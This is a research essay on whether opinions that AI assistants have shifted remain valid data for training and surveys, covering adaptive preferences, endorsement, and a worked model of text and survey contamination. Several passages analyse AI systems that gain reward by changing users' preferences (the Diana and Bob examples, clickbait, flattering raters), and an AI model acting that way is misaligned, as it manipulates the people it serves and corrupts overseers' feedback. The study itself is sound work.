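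Developers could measure such changes by having new raters judge the same set of answer pairs every year. If the choices change, either tastes have shifted or different kinds of people are doing the rating. Including pairs of human-written answers from old question-and-answer websites would help show whether a change in taste is specific to chatbot prose. To test whether exposure causes the change, developers could randomly assign new raters to use one of two chatbots with different writing styles for a month, then have everyone judge the same pairs.

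## Whether an opinion that AI has changed is still good data

Suppose such an experiment found that raters who spent a month with one chatbot came to prefer its style. Their new ratings would be sincere, but the developer would still have to decide whether to train the chatbot on preferences it had caused. The same problem arises with opinions. People who wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media were more likely to say in a survey afterwards that social media is good for society, and many of them may have meant it.

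### Accuracy and authority

A record of an opinion is accurate if it correctly reports what a person thinks now. It has authority if what the person thinks should guide a particular decision, such as how to train the AI system that helped form the opinion. Carroll and colleagues raise the question of authority by asking which of a person's preferences should count once an AI system can influence those preferences.

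Suppose a woman leaned towards "no" until an assistant helped her write a post in praise of social media. If she now ticks "yes" because she believes it, her answer is accurate but contaminated, because she would have ticked "no" without the assistant. A pollster who wants to predict her vote next week needs only an accurate answer. The company that trains the assistant has a harder decision about whether to use it, because the company would be learning an opinion that its own product gave her.

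If she ticked "yes" only to be consistent with her post, her answer isn't accurate. Even a sincere answer may not stay accurate for long, since most of the shift Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded months later.

An old record can also be inaccurate and still have some authority. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. Her first instruction no longer describes what she wants, but she gave it for exactly this situation.

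### Diana and the personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories has a counterpart in which the influence is more appealing. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. At each step, an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she is energised, she wants them at all times, even when she is tired.

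| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | +10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | +100 |

If one fixed state $\theta$ supplies all the ratings, the value of a plan with actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ over $H$ steps is

$$U_\theta = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(a_t)$$

A system can instead use the ratings Diana gives at each step, which means replacing $\theta$ with her state at that time, $\theta_t$. Over three steps, starting from tired, the totals are:

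| Whose ratings count | Never nudge | Always nudge | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana, as she was at the start | 30 | −300 | Never nudge |
| Energised Diana | −300 | 300 | Always nudge |
| Diana at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always nudge |
| Diana as she is at the end | 30 | 300 | Always nudge |

The third row shows why a system may gain by changing the preferences that determine its reward. Nudging gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, so it beats doing nothing when −100 + 100(*H* − 1) > 10*H*, which is true for three or more steps. Under the rule in the last row, changing her is better even with a single step.

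Bob's ratings are identical to Diana's, with conspiracy content in place of nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want a recommender to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings can't approve the first and reject the second. Survey data have the same limitation. If two people's answers both move from 2 to 4, one because she learned something and the other because an assistant steered her, the numbers are the same.

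The totals also depend on comparing ratings from different states, as if 100 points meant the same to both Dianas. If tired Diana knew that her later self would outvote her, she could rate a nudge at −1,000, and energised Diana could raise her own rating in reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never reach a stable result.

### Respect for the current opinion

Some people would go by the current opinion. They argue that it belongs to the person whatever caused it, and that overriding it is paternalistic. Parents, friends and newspapers influence everyone's opinions, so a researcher who discards the opinions he considers badly caused replaces other people's judgement with his own. Carroll and colleagues take this argument seriously even in the trainer's case, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone.

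If an opinion that AI has changed still counts as good data, a company could change people's opinions and cite the new ones as proof that it was serving them well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a developer who checks only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects people's agency or has succeeded in shaping what they want.

Designing a system to serve the present opinion and plan no further than the present step would prevent some kinds of influence, but not those that raise ratings immediately. A trainer designed this way would leave Diana alone while she is tired, because her later ratings would not affect what it does. But in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait earns a high rating at once and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that considers only the present step chooses it every time. A chatbot can likewise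 win a rater's approval for a single answer through flattery or by leaving something out.

### When the cause matters

On another view, an opinion that someone changed for good reasons deserves more weight than one that changed without her noticing. The classic discussion is Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983 and named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks this only because he expects to go without the grapes, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Keeping them from him would be harmless only if satisfying wants were all that counted. Elster calls preferences that have adjusted to the available options "adaptive preferences". A rater who has only ever seen long, cautious answers might come to like them in the same way, and her ratings would then be a poor reason for offering nothing else.

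A co-writing assistant doesn't put any opinion out of reach, so we need a broader account of its influence. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that people fail to decide for themselves when the influence on them is "covert", meaning that it could not explain their preference if they were aware of it. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting ice cream and believing they want it for its taste. Someone who knows her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to enjoy them is not under covert influence, even though her preferences end up matching her options.

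Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the same two cases by whether the person's preferences end up coherent, as they do after deliberate planning but not after sour grapes. Researchers could look for inconsistency in a survey. If the woman now calls social media good for society but still agrees with every statement about its harms, her "yes" may not fit the rest of what she thinks. This would be weak evidence, though, since people who have never used AI also hold inconsistent opinions.

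Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences can become better informed through learning and reflection, but not through drift or adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

Co-writing is hard to classify in these terms. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said she wouldn't have thought of misinformation without the assistant. Misinformation is a real consideration, and she can check it. But the assistant offered considerations from only one side, and Mor Naaman says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. Her opinion could come both from her reasons, as she would say, and from the assistant's influence, as an observer would say.

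People who think an opinion's cause matters can keep an opinion that AI has changed but give it less weight. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss adaptive preferences completely.

### Endorsement

Researchers can also leave the decision to the person, by telling her how her opinion changed and asking whether she stands by it. They then don't have to sort good causes from bad. This idea draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones, such as a wish to be less easily swayed. Colburn also requires endorsement, but counts a person as endorsing a value if she would endorse it on reflection, even if she has never reflected on it.

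The main objection comes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. In her example, which Colburn discusses, a woman has grown up believing that a wife should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. This higher-order preference for obedience comes from the same upbringing that made her obedient.

People whose opinions AI has changed can likewise approve of the change because of its effect on them. Diana is glad of the nudges once they have energised her, and Bob may be just as glad of his conversion once it has happened. Asking people before the change has the opposite bias, because tired Diana and unconverted Bob would both refuse. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express preferences about being changed, and suggest adding one.

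People's general views can also conflict with their judgements of particular cases. The writers Röttger and colleagues studied objected to AI's distortions in general but still preferred the AI's text, and either response could count as their considered view.

### When people know about the bias and keep the opinion

In the 2026 co-writing experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes. People who kept their new opinions after learning of the influence didn't necessarily endorse the change, because the survey measured their views on issues such as the death penalty, not how they felt about having changed their minds.

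Crisp's cinema example shows how opposite reactions can lead to the same answer. Someone who learns about the hidden adverts may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, or she may reject the desire but still feel it. In both cases, she would say in a survey that she wants ice cream. Similarly, one participant might decide that the assistant's argument was sound regardless of its source, while another might resent the steering but be unable to return to her earlier view.

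It may be reasonable for people to keep an opinion that AI has changed, even after a debriefing. Williams-Ceci points out in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that debriefings can protect people against misinformation. Those debriefings give people a false claim to discard. But an assistant can steer people with true, one-sided arguments, which remain true after a debriefing.

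A person can know that an assistant is biased without knowing that it changed her opinion. According to AIhub, most participants in the 2023 experiment didn't realise that the assistant was influencing them, and someone who doesn't believe that her opinion changed can't endorse the change. The influence could also still have been covert in Colburn's sense, because a participant can know about the bias and still believe that her opinion rests entirely on her own reasons.

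A better test would show each participant her answer from before the task, tell her which side the assistant favoured, and ask which of her two answers she would want a developer to use. One of the 2026 experiments recorded opinions weeks in advance, so such a test is feasible.

Whether someone would endorse a changed opinion on learning how the change came about may have no single answer, because it might depend on how researchers describe the AI's influence. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful while trying to persuade people to give up economic views that most economists reject. Some participants first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and one version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive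 abilities* reports that perceived bias made the chatbot less persuasive. A pointed disclosure can therefore lead people to reject truthful arguments, and a bland one may leave them content with having been steered.

### Opinions as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not make any one of these opinions the target. They treat the preferences researchers collect as information about what people care about, and argue that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help her make an informed choice, and put her values ahead of her immediate requests when they conflict. It would also let her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating them. But this requires distinguishing acceptable change from manipulation, which people who focus on causes also have to do.

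Value-level data could help, but only if AI hasn't changed the values too. If Diana says both when tired and when energised that her health matters more to her than an evening's comfort, that is a reason to nudge her. If Bob cares about the truth in both states, that is a reason not to convert him. The woman's "no" and "yes" might both rest on concern for the people close to her, and a developer could then ask which answer fits the evidence about social media. *Constructive Alignment* adds that when preferences at different levels conflict, it is unclear which level should be authoritative.

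### Three labels for one survey answer

Suppose the woman's "yes" is sincere, and the developer knows that she gave it after writing with an assistant that favoured social media.

| View | Label for her "yes" | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Her current opinion decides | Accurate, and a proper guide | Evidence that she didn't mean it |
| The cause matters | Accurate, but a doubtful guide for this assistant | Evidence that she weighed the arguments herself, including those on the other side |
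| Her endorsement decides | Accurate, with its authority still unknown | Her response after seeing her earlier "no" and learning what the assistant did |

A developer cannot apply the last two labels if the dataset contains only the word "yes". Researchers would also need to keep her earlier answer, a note of how she had used AI, and ideally her reaction to learning about its influence.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that a system should act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever state they were in. A cautious developer who has people's earlier and later survey answers could adapt this rule by relying on questions where the two agree. The rule protects both a person's earlier and later views, but the trainer could never nudge Diana, and the developer would learn nothing from questions on which people had changed their minds for good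 reasons.

A developer with a comparison group can correct the data differently, by using the opinions people would have held without the assistant. In the 2023 experiment, for example, the developer could use the answers of people who wrote alone, and would not need to know whose minds the assistant had changed. Carroll and colleagues object that rules of this kind give up any improvement AI could bring. Here, the developer would also lose whatever people had rightly learned from the assistant.

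## A worked model of how long text and value data stay usable

A developer who wants the opinions people would hold without AI needs to know how much the available data differ from those opinions. Nobody has measured this difference for a whole population, but a simple model with round numbers can show which quantities matter most and how much longer survey answers might stay usable than text. The model is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions are probably wrong.

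### Adoption limits

Let $p$ be the share of people who use assistants that all lean the same way on some question. Using one moves a person's attitude by $A$ standard deviations. The person's text moves by a further $m$, because it contains words the person accepted without agreeing with them. Nobody else's opinion changes. The average error, or bias, is then

$$\text{text bias} = p\,(m+A) \qquad\qquad \text{survey bias} = p\,A$$

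The co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests rough values for $A$ and $m$. The assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and written stance by 0.5, so $A = 0.2$ and $m = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. This subtraction assumes that a shift of one standard deviation represents the same change in opinion on both measures, which may not be true.

Suppose the developer can tolerate a bias of 0.1, or five percentage points on a yes/no question with an even split. Text reaches that limit when 0.1/0.5 = 20% of people use the assistants, and honest survey answers reach it at 0.1/0.2 = 50%. Among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, the written effect was only 0.34, which would let usage rise to 0.1/0.34 = 29% before text reached the limit.

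How long the data stay usable depends on how fast adoption grows. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. If $p$ grew from zero at 8 percentage points a year, new text would stay within the tolerance for two and a half years, and new survey answers for just over six years.

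The web figure counts pages rather than people, and some AI-written pages, such as a roofer's, express no opinion. But if every AI-written page carried the full written shift of 0.5, the bias of the web as a whole would already be 0.12. The share of AI-written pages was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia's and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least central ones, which include small businesses and personal sites. On the same assumption, a developer who kept only the central sites would get a bias of about 0.06, but would lose many of the places where ordinary people write.

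### Repeated use and AI-generated answers

People who use an assistant once a month may still carry part of the last shift when the next one arrives. If 40% of each shift survives the interval, close to the one-month carry-over in the chatbot experiments, the total after a second exposure is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. After a third it is 0.31, and it approaches

$$A_{\text{repeated}} = \frac{A}{1-c} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.4} \approx 0.33$$

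where $c$ is the carry-over. The limits fall to about 16% for text and 30% for surveys.

The shift is 0.33 just after each exposure and fades to 0.13 just before the next. A survey taken just before the next exposure would stay within the tolerance until 75% of people used the assistants. Researchers can time a survey this way, but not co-written text, because people produce it during the exposure.

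The formula gives implausibly large shifts for frequent use. If a shift faded steadily to 40% over a month, 81% of it would remain after a week, and weekly use would push attitudes by more than one standard deviation. Early fading is probably faster, and shifts may also level off because an assistant has little left to change once a person shares its view. Suppose the assistant's position is 0.5 standard deviations from the person's original view and each exposure closes 40% of the remaining distance. The first exposure still moves the person by 0.2, but the total shift levels off at 0.26 with monthly use and 0.39 with weekly use. The survey limits are then 38% for monthly use and 26% for weekly use.

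Some survey responses come from an AI system and contain no human opinion at all. If these make up a share $q$ of the responses and differ from the human average by $D$, the survey bias becomes

$$\text{survey bias} = (1-q)\,p\,A + q\,D$$

With $q = 5\%$ and $D = 1$ standard deviation in the direction of the assistants' lean, the AI responses alone cause a bias of 0.05. The survey limit falls from 50% to 0.05/0.19, or about 26%. At $q = 10\%$ the AI responses use up the whole tolerance, even if no human respondent has ever used an assistant. Researchers have found that AI responses make up less than 5% of the total on most survey platforms and more than 5% on MTurk.

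| Assumptions | Limit for text | Limit for surveys |
|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 20% | 50% |
| Monthly exposure, 40% carry-over | 16% | 30% |
| One exposure, 5% AI-generated survey responses | 20% | 26% |
| Monthly exposure and 5% AI-generated survey responses | 16% | 16% |

In the last row, surveys no longer have any advantage over text. That row makes text look better than it should, because the model doesn't count posts published by automated accounts. But it shows that the advantage of surveys depends heavily on keeping AI-generated responses out.

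If assistants change values less than they change opinions, surveys of values would stay usable longer. With a shift of 0.1 instead of 0.2 (the 0.1 is only a guess), honest answers to a values questionnaire would stay within the tolerance after one exposure even if everyone used the assistants. With monthly exposure, they would stay within it as long as no more than 60% of people used them.

### New data or an old archive

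An archive from before ChatGPT avoids these errors but goes stale. If opinion drifts by $\delta$ standard deviations a year in one direction, an archive that is $T$ years old has an error of $\delta T$. It is as wrong as new data when

$$T_{\text{survey}} = \frac{pA}{\delta} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{text}} = \frac{p\,(m+A)}{\delta}$$

A drift of 0.02 a year is near the upper end for a slow item in the American panels. At that rate, with $p = 50\%$, new survey answers are as wrong as a five-year-old archive, and new text is as wrong as a 12.5-year-old one.

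| Drift per year (standard deviations) | Archive as wrong as new survey answers | Archive as wrong as new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 years old | 25 years old |
| 0.02 | 5 years old | 12.5 years old |
| 0.05 | 2 years old | 5 years old |
| 0.1 | 1 year old | 2.5 years old |

In October 2026, a survey from just before ChatGPT's release is nearly four years old. At a drift of 0.02 a year, its error is about 0.08, slightly lower than that of a new survey when half the population uses the assistants. At 0.1, the rate for an opinion that follows the news, its error is nearly 0.4, and even new co-written text would be a better guide. A developer therefore can't choose one cutoff date for all questions. Drift depends on the subject, so essays and survey answers from the same year go stale at the same rate if they record the same opinion. The type of data affects how contaminated they are.

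The errors in an old archive and a new survey can sometimes offset each other. If support for a view has been rising and AI assistants also push it up, the archive's figure is too low and the survey's is too high, so the true figure lies between them. If support has been rising but the assistants push it down, both figures are too low. A developer who averages the two without knowing which way the assistants push opinion could be confident in a wrong answer.

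The model measures error against what people would think without AI. For a pollster who only wants current opinion, new honest answers have no bias, and the archive misses both the drift and the change AI has caused.

AI can also make an archive look more current than it is. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant pulls a person towards its record of their values with a default strength of 0.1, while changing circumstances pull the person towards new values with a strength of 0.05. If nobody updates the record, people's values follow only 0.05/0.15, or a third, of the change in their circumstances. A researcher who compared the record with a new survey would find little drift and might conclude that the record was still accurate, even though assistants trained on it had helped to keep people's values close to it.

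### The limits of filtering

A perfect filter for AI-assisted text would remove $m$, because that part of the shift exists only in text written with the assistant. It wouldn't remove $A$, which also affects posts that people write without it. Filtered text and honest surveys therefore have the same remaining bias, $pA$, provided AI users are equally common in both.

Filtering can change that proportion. Suppose half the population uses assistants to write half of their posts. After filtering out the assisted posts, users are still half the people but write only a third of the remaining posts. The bias from changed attitudes falls from 0.1 to 0.067, but the collection now underrepresents AI users. If users' opinions differed from other people's by 0.3 standard deviations before they used assistants, in the direction the assistants push, the two errors nearly cancel and leave a bias of 0.02.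 If they differed by 0.3 in the opposite direction, the errors add up to a bias of 0.12, which is larger than in a survey.

Real filters also have trouble with text that a person and an AI system have written together. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) argues that articles and posts that the two draft and edit together over several rounds don't fit into either the human or the AI category. The paper's theory implies that models can keep improving while the web fills with AI text, as long as enough good original content keeps arriving. But the paper also warns that models can reproduce systematic distortions in the real data. A shift in attitudes would be such a distortion, and the new original content would contain it.

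Filters go out of date because human writing changes. Developers usually train them on text from before 2022, which they know people wrote. To test how such text ages, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, treated 2010 as the year chatbots arrived. They trained detectors on scientific abstracts from that year and tested them on later ones, all written before ChatGPT. Their standard detector correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years.

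These mistakes could bias a filtered collection towards the past. If a detector rejects human sentences because they differ from sentences written ten years earlier, it will remove more text from people who write in newer ways. If those people also hold newer opinions, filtering will make the opinions in the collection more out of date.

Ren and colleagues also trained a detector on known AI text together with unlabelled text from the year under study. It recognised human sentences almost as well at the end of the decade (89.8%) as at the start (90.2%), although it was less good at detecting AI text. They don't know whether it would keep working after many more years of change, especially if people begin to write more like chatbots. New text that is certain to be human would help, but developers would have to pay writers and make sure they didn't use AI, and paid writing differs from what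 people write for themselves.

### Influence on people who don't use AI

The model assumes that assistants change only their users' attitudes. But other people read what those users post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which each person repeatedly averages their own starting opinion with the opinions they see in other people's posts. An AI system edits each post, moving the opinion in it part of the way towards the system's own fixed position. Readers take the edited post for the author's opinion.

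Let $s$ be the weight people give to their own starting opinion, and $k$ the share of an author's opinion that survives the edit. If everyone posts through the AI system, is equally stubborn and has as much influence on friends as they have in return, then

$$\text{long-run shift in opinion} = \frac{1-s}{s+(1-s)(1-k)} \times \text{average shift from one edit}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $k = 0.9$, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. An edit that moves posts by 0.05 standard deviations would eventually move opinions by nearly 0.1, the developer's entire tolerance. This would happen even if editing a post never directly changed its author's mind, because the shift $m$, which the simple model confines to text, would reach survey answers through people who read the posts.

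The multiplier can be larger. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts in which 60% of users let a model edit their posts on abortion, and the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average shift from one edit. The network and the edits came from real data, but the opinions and how stubbornly users held them were simulated, and users learned nothing from outside the network. The result is a reason to treat the 50% survey limit as optimistic, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

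### Opposite leans and lost variety

Some evidence supports the assumption of a common lean. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to improve human posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. On each topic, the models mostly pushed the posts in the same direction, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism. But the models described atheism positively when asked about it directly, so a developer can't reliably predict the direction by asking a model for its opinion.

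Companies can also give their products different leanings. When the researchers ran Grok with the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" feature, it supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced this mainly to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. In the same study, a model that edited posts shifted them in favour of abortion.

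If a quarter of people use an assistant that moves their opinions up by 0.2 and another quarter use one that moves them down by 0.2, the shifts cancel and the average is the same as it would be without AI. If chance decides who uses which assistant, the spread of opinion grows by only 1%. But if people choose the assistant that already agrees with them, users above the average move up and users below it move down. The spread then grows by about 9%, and society looks more divided than it would be without AI.

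Convergence has the reverse effect. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and half the population moves a fifth of the way towards the average. The average stays the same and the spread falls by 9%, but the share of people more than two of the original standard deviations from the average falls by over a third, from about 4.6% to 2.9%. A developer who wants a system to respect minority views would have fewer of the answers that matter most for that purpose.

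*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) adds an AI "oracle" to a model in which people average their opinions with those of others who already think similarly. The oracle can report the average opinion of the whole group. In the extreme case where everyone consults it and nobody can check the truth independently, all opinions converge on one value. The paper suggests adding competing oracles, which would be a natural way to study assistants with different leanings. Since opinions can spread out or converge while the average stays the same, a developer needs separate tolerances for the average and the spread.

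### Few clean answers or many biased ones

Collecting more text doesn't reduce the bias. A random sample of $n$ people whose opinions AI hasn't changed has a typical sampling error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. When half the population uses the assistants, text has a bias of 0.25 standard deviations, so a random sample of 16 unaffected people would estimate the average about as well as millions of posts. Honest survey answers have a bias of 0.1, so it would take a random sample of 100 unaffected people to do about as well as a very large survey.

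Old surveys often have a thousand or more such people, but they answered only the questions asked at the time. No survey from 2015 included a question about whether a chatbot should remember what its users tell it about their health. Old text covers many more subjects, and a developer might find related views in arguments about medical records or diaries. For a new question, the developer must in practice choose between biased new data and a guess based on older data about people's more general values.

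### Methods of correction

Researchers can combine plentiful text with a small survey through prediction-powered inference. They first train a model to predict each person's survey answer from other information, such as their posts. They apply it to a large group and then use a smaller group, who also answered the survey, to measure how wrong the predictions are. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the estimate of the average as

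$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average prediction for the large group of $N$ people, and the second is the average error among the $n$ people who gave real answers $Y_i$. Suppose the predictions average 3.6 on a five-point scale for 100,000 people. They average 3.5 for the 500 survey respondents, whose real answers average 3.2. The correction is −0.3, so the final estimate is 3.3.

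Unlike filtering, this removes $m$ without anyone having to identify AI-assisted text. The correction will be wrong if the survey respondents don't resemble the larger group. The gain in precision can also be modest. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) calculates that predictions that explain 10% of the variation in answers make a survey about as precise as one with 11% more people, so 1,000 respondents would count as roughly 1,110. Because the correction comes from the survey answers, it doesn't remove $A$. If an assistant has changed what the 500 people think, the method will reproduce their changed opinions.

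To estimate $A$, researchers could use panels that began before ChatGPT and compare regular AI users with people who use little AI. Suppose opinion would have risen by 0.1 between 2021 and 2026 without AI. Among regular users, who are half the panel, it rose by 0.3 because the assistants added 0.2. Among the others, it rose by 0.15 because conversations and AI-influenced posts added 0.05. The total bias is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The difference between the groups is 0.15, so the researchers would subtract 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. This leaves a bias of 0.05, which is within the survey's tolerance. The correction works only if both groups would have changed equally without AI, which is doubtful on partisan questions because Democrats and Republicans use AI at different rates.

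Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to estimate a recommender's influence on people's preferences without a group of non-users (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what those people chose, to learn how preferences respond to content. They then use the model to predict how the same people's preferences would have changed with randomly chosen content, and call these changes natural preference shifts. The difference between these shifts and the shifts under the real recommender is the estimate of its influence. They also compare people's preferences with their initial ones, but call that baseline very crude because preferences change without a recommender too.

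Random content is harder to define for chatbots. A company could assign each user an assistant with a randomly chosen lean. The influences would then roughly cancel in the average, and the company could measure how large they were, but it would be deliberately steering people.

Researchers have tested the recommender method only in simulation, because they can't observe real people's true preferences. The learned model correctly ranked recommenders by how well they served people, but its scores were much less accurate. For example, it estimated a score of 2.05, based on users' natural preferences, for a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement, but the true score was −1.09. A developer could use such estimates to choose the less manipulative of two systems, but subtracting them from survey answers could leave much of the error in place.
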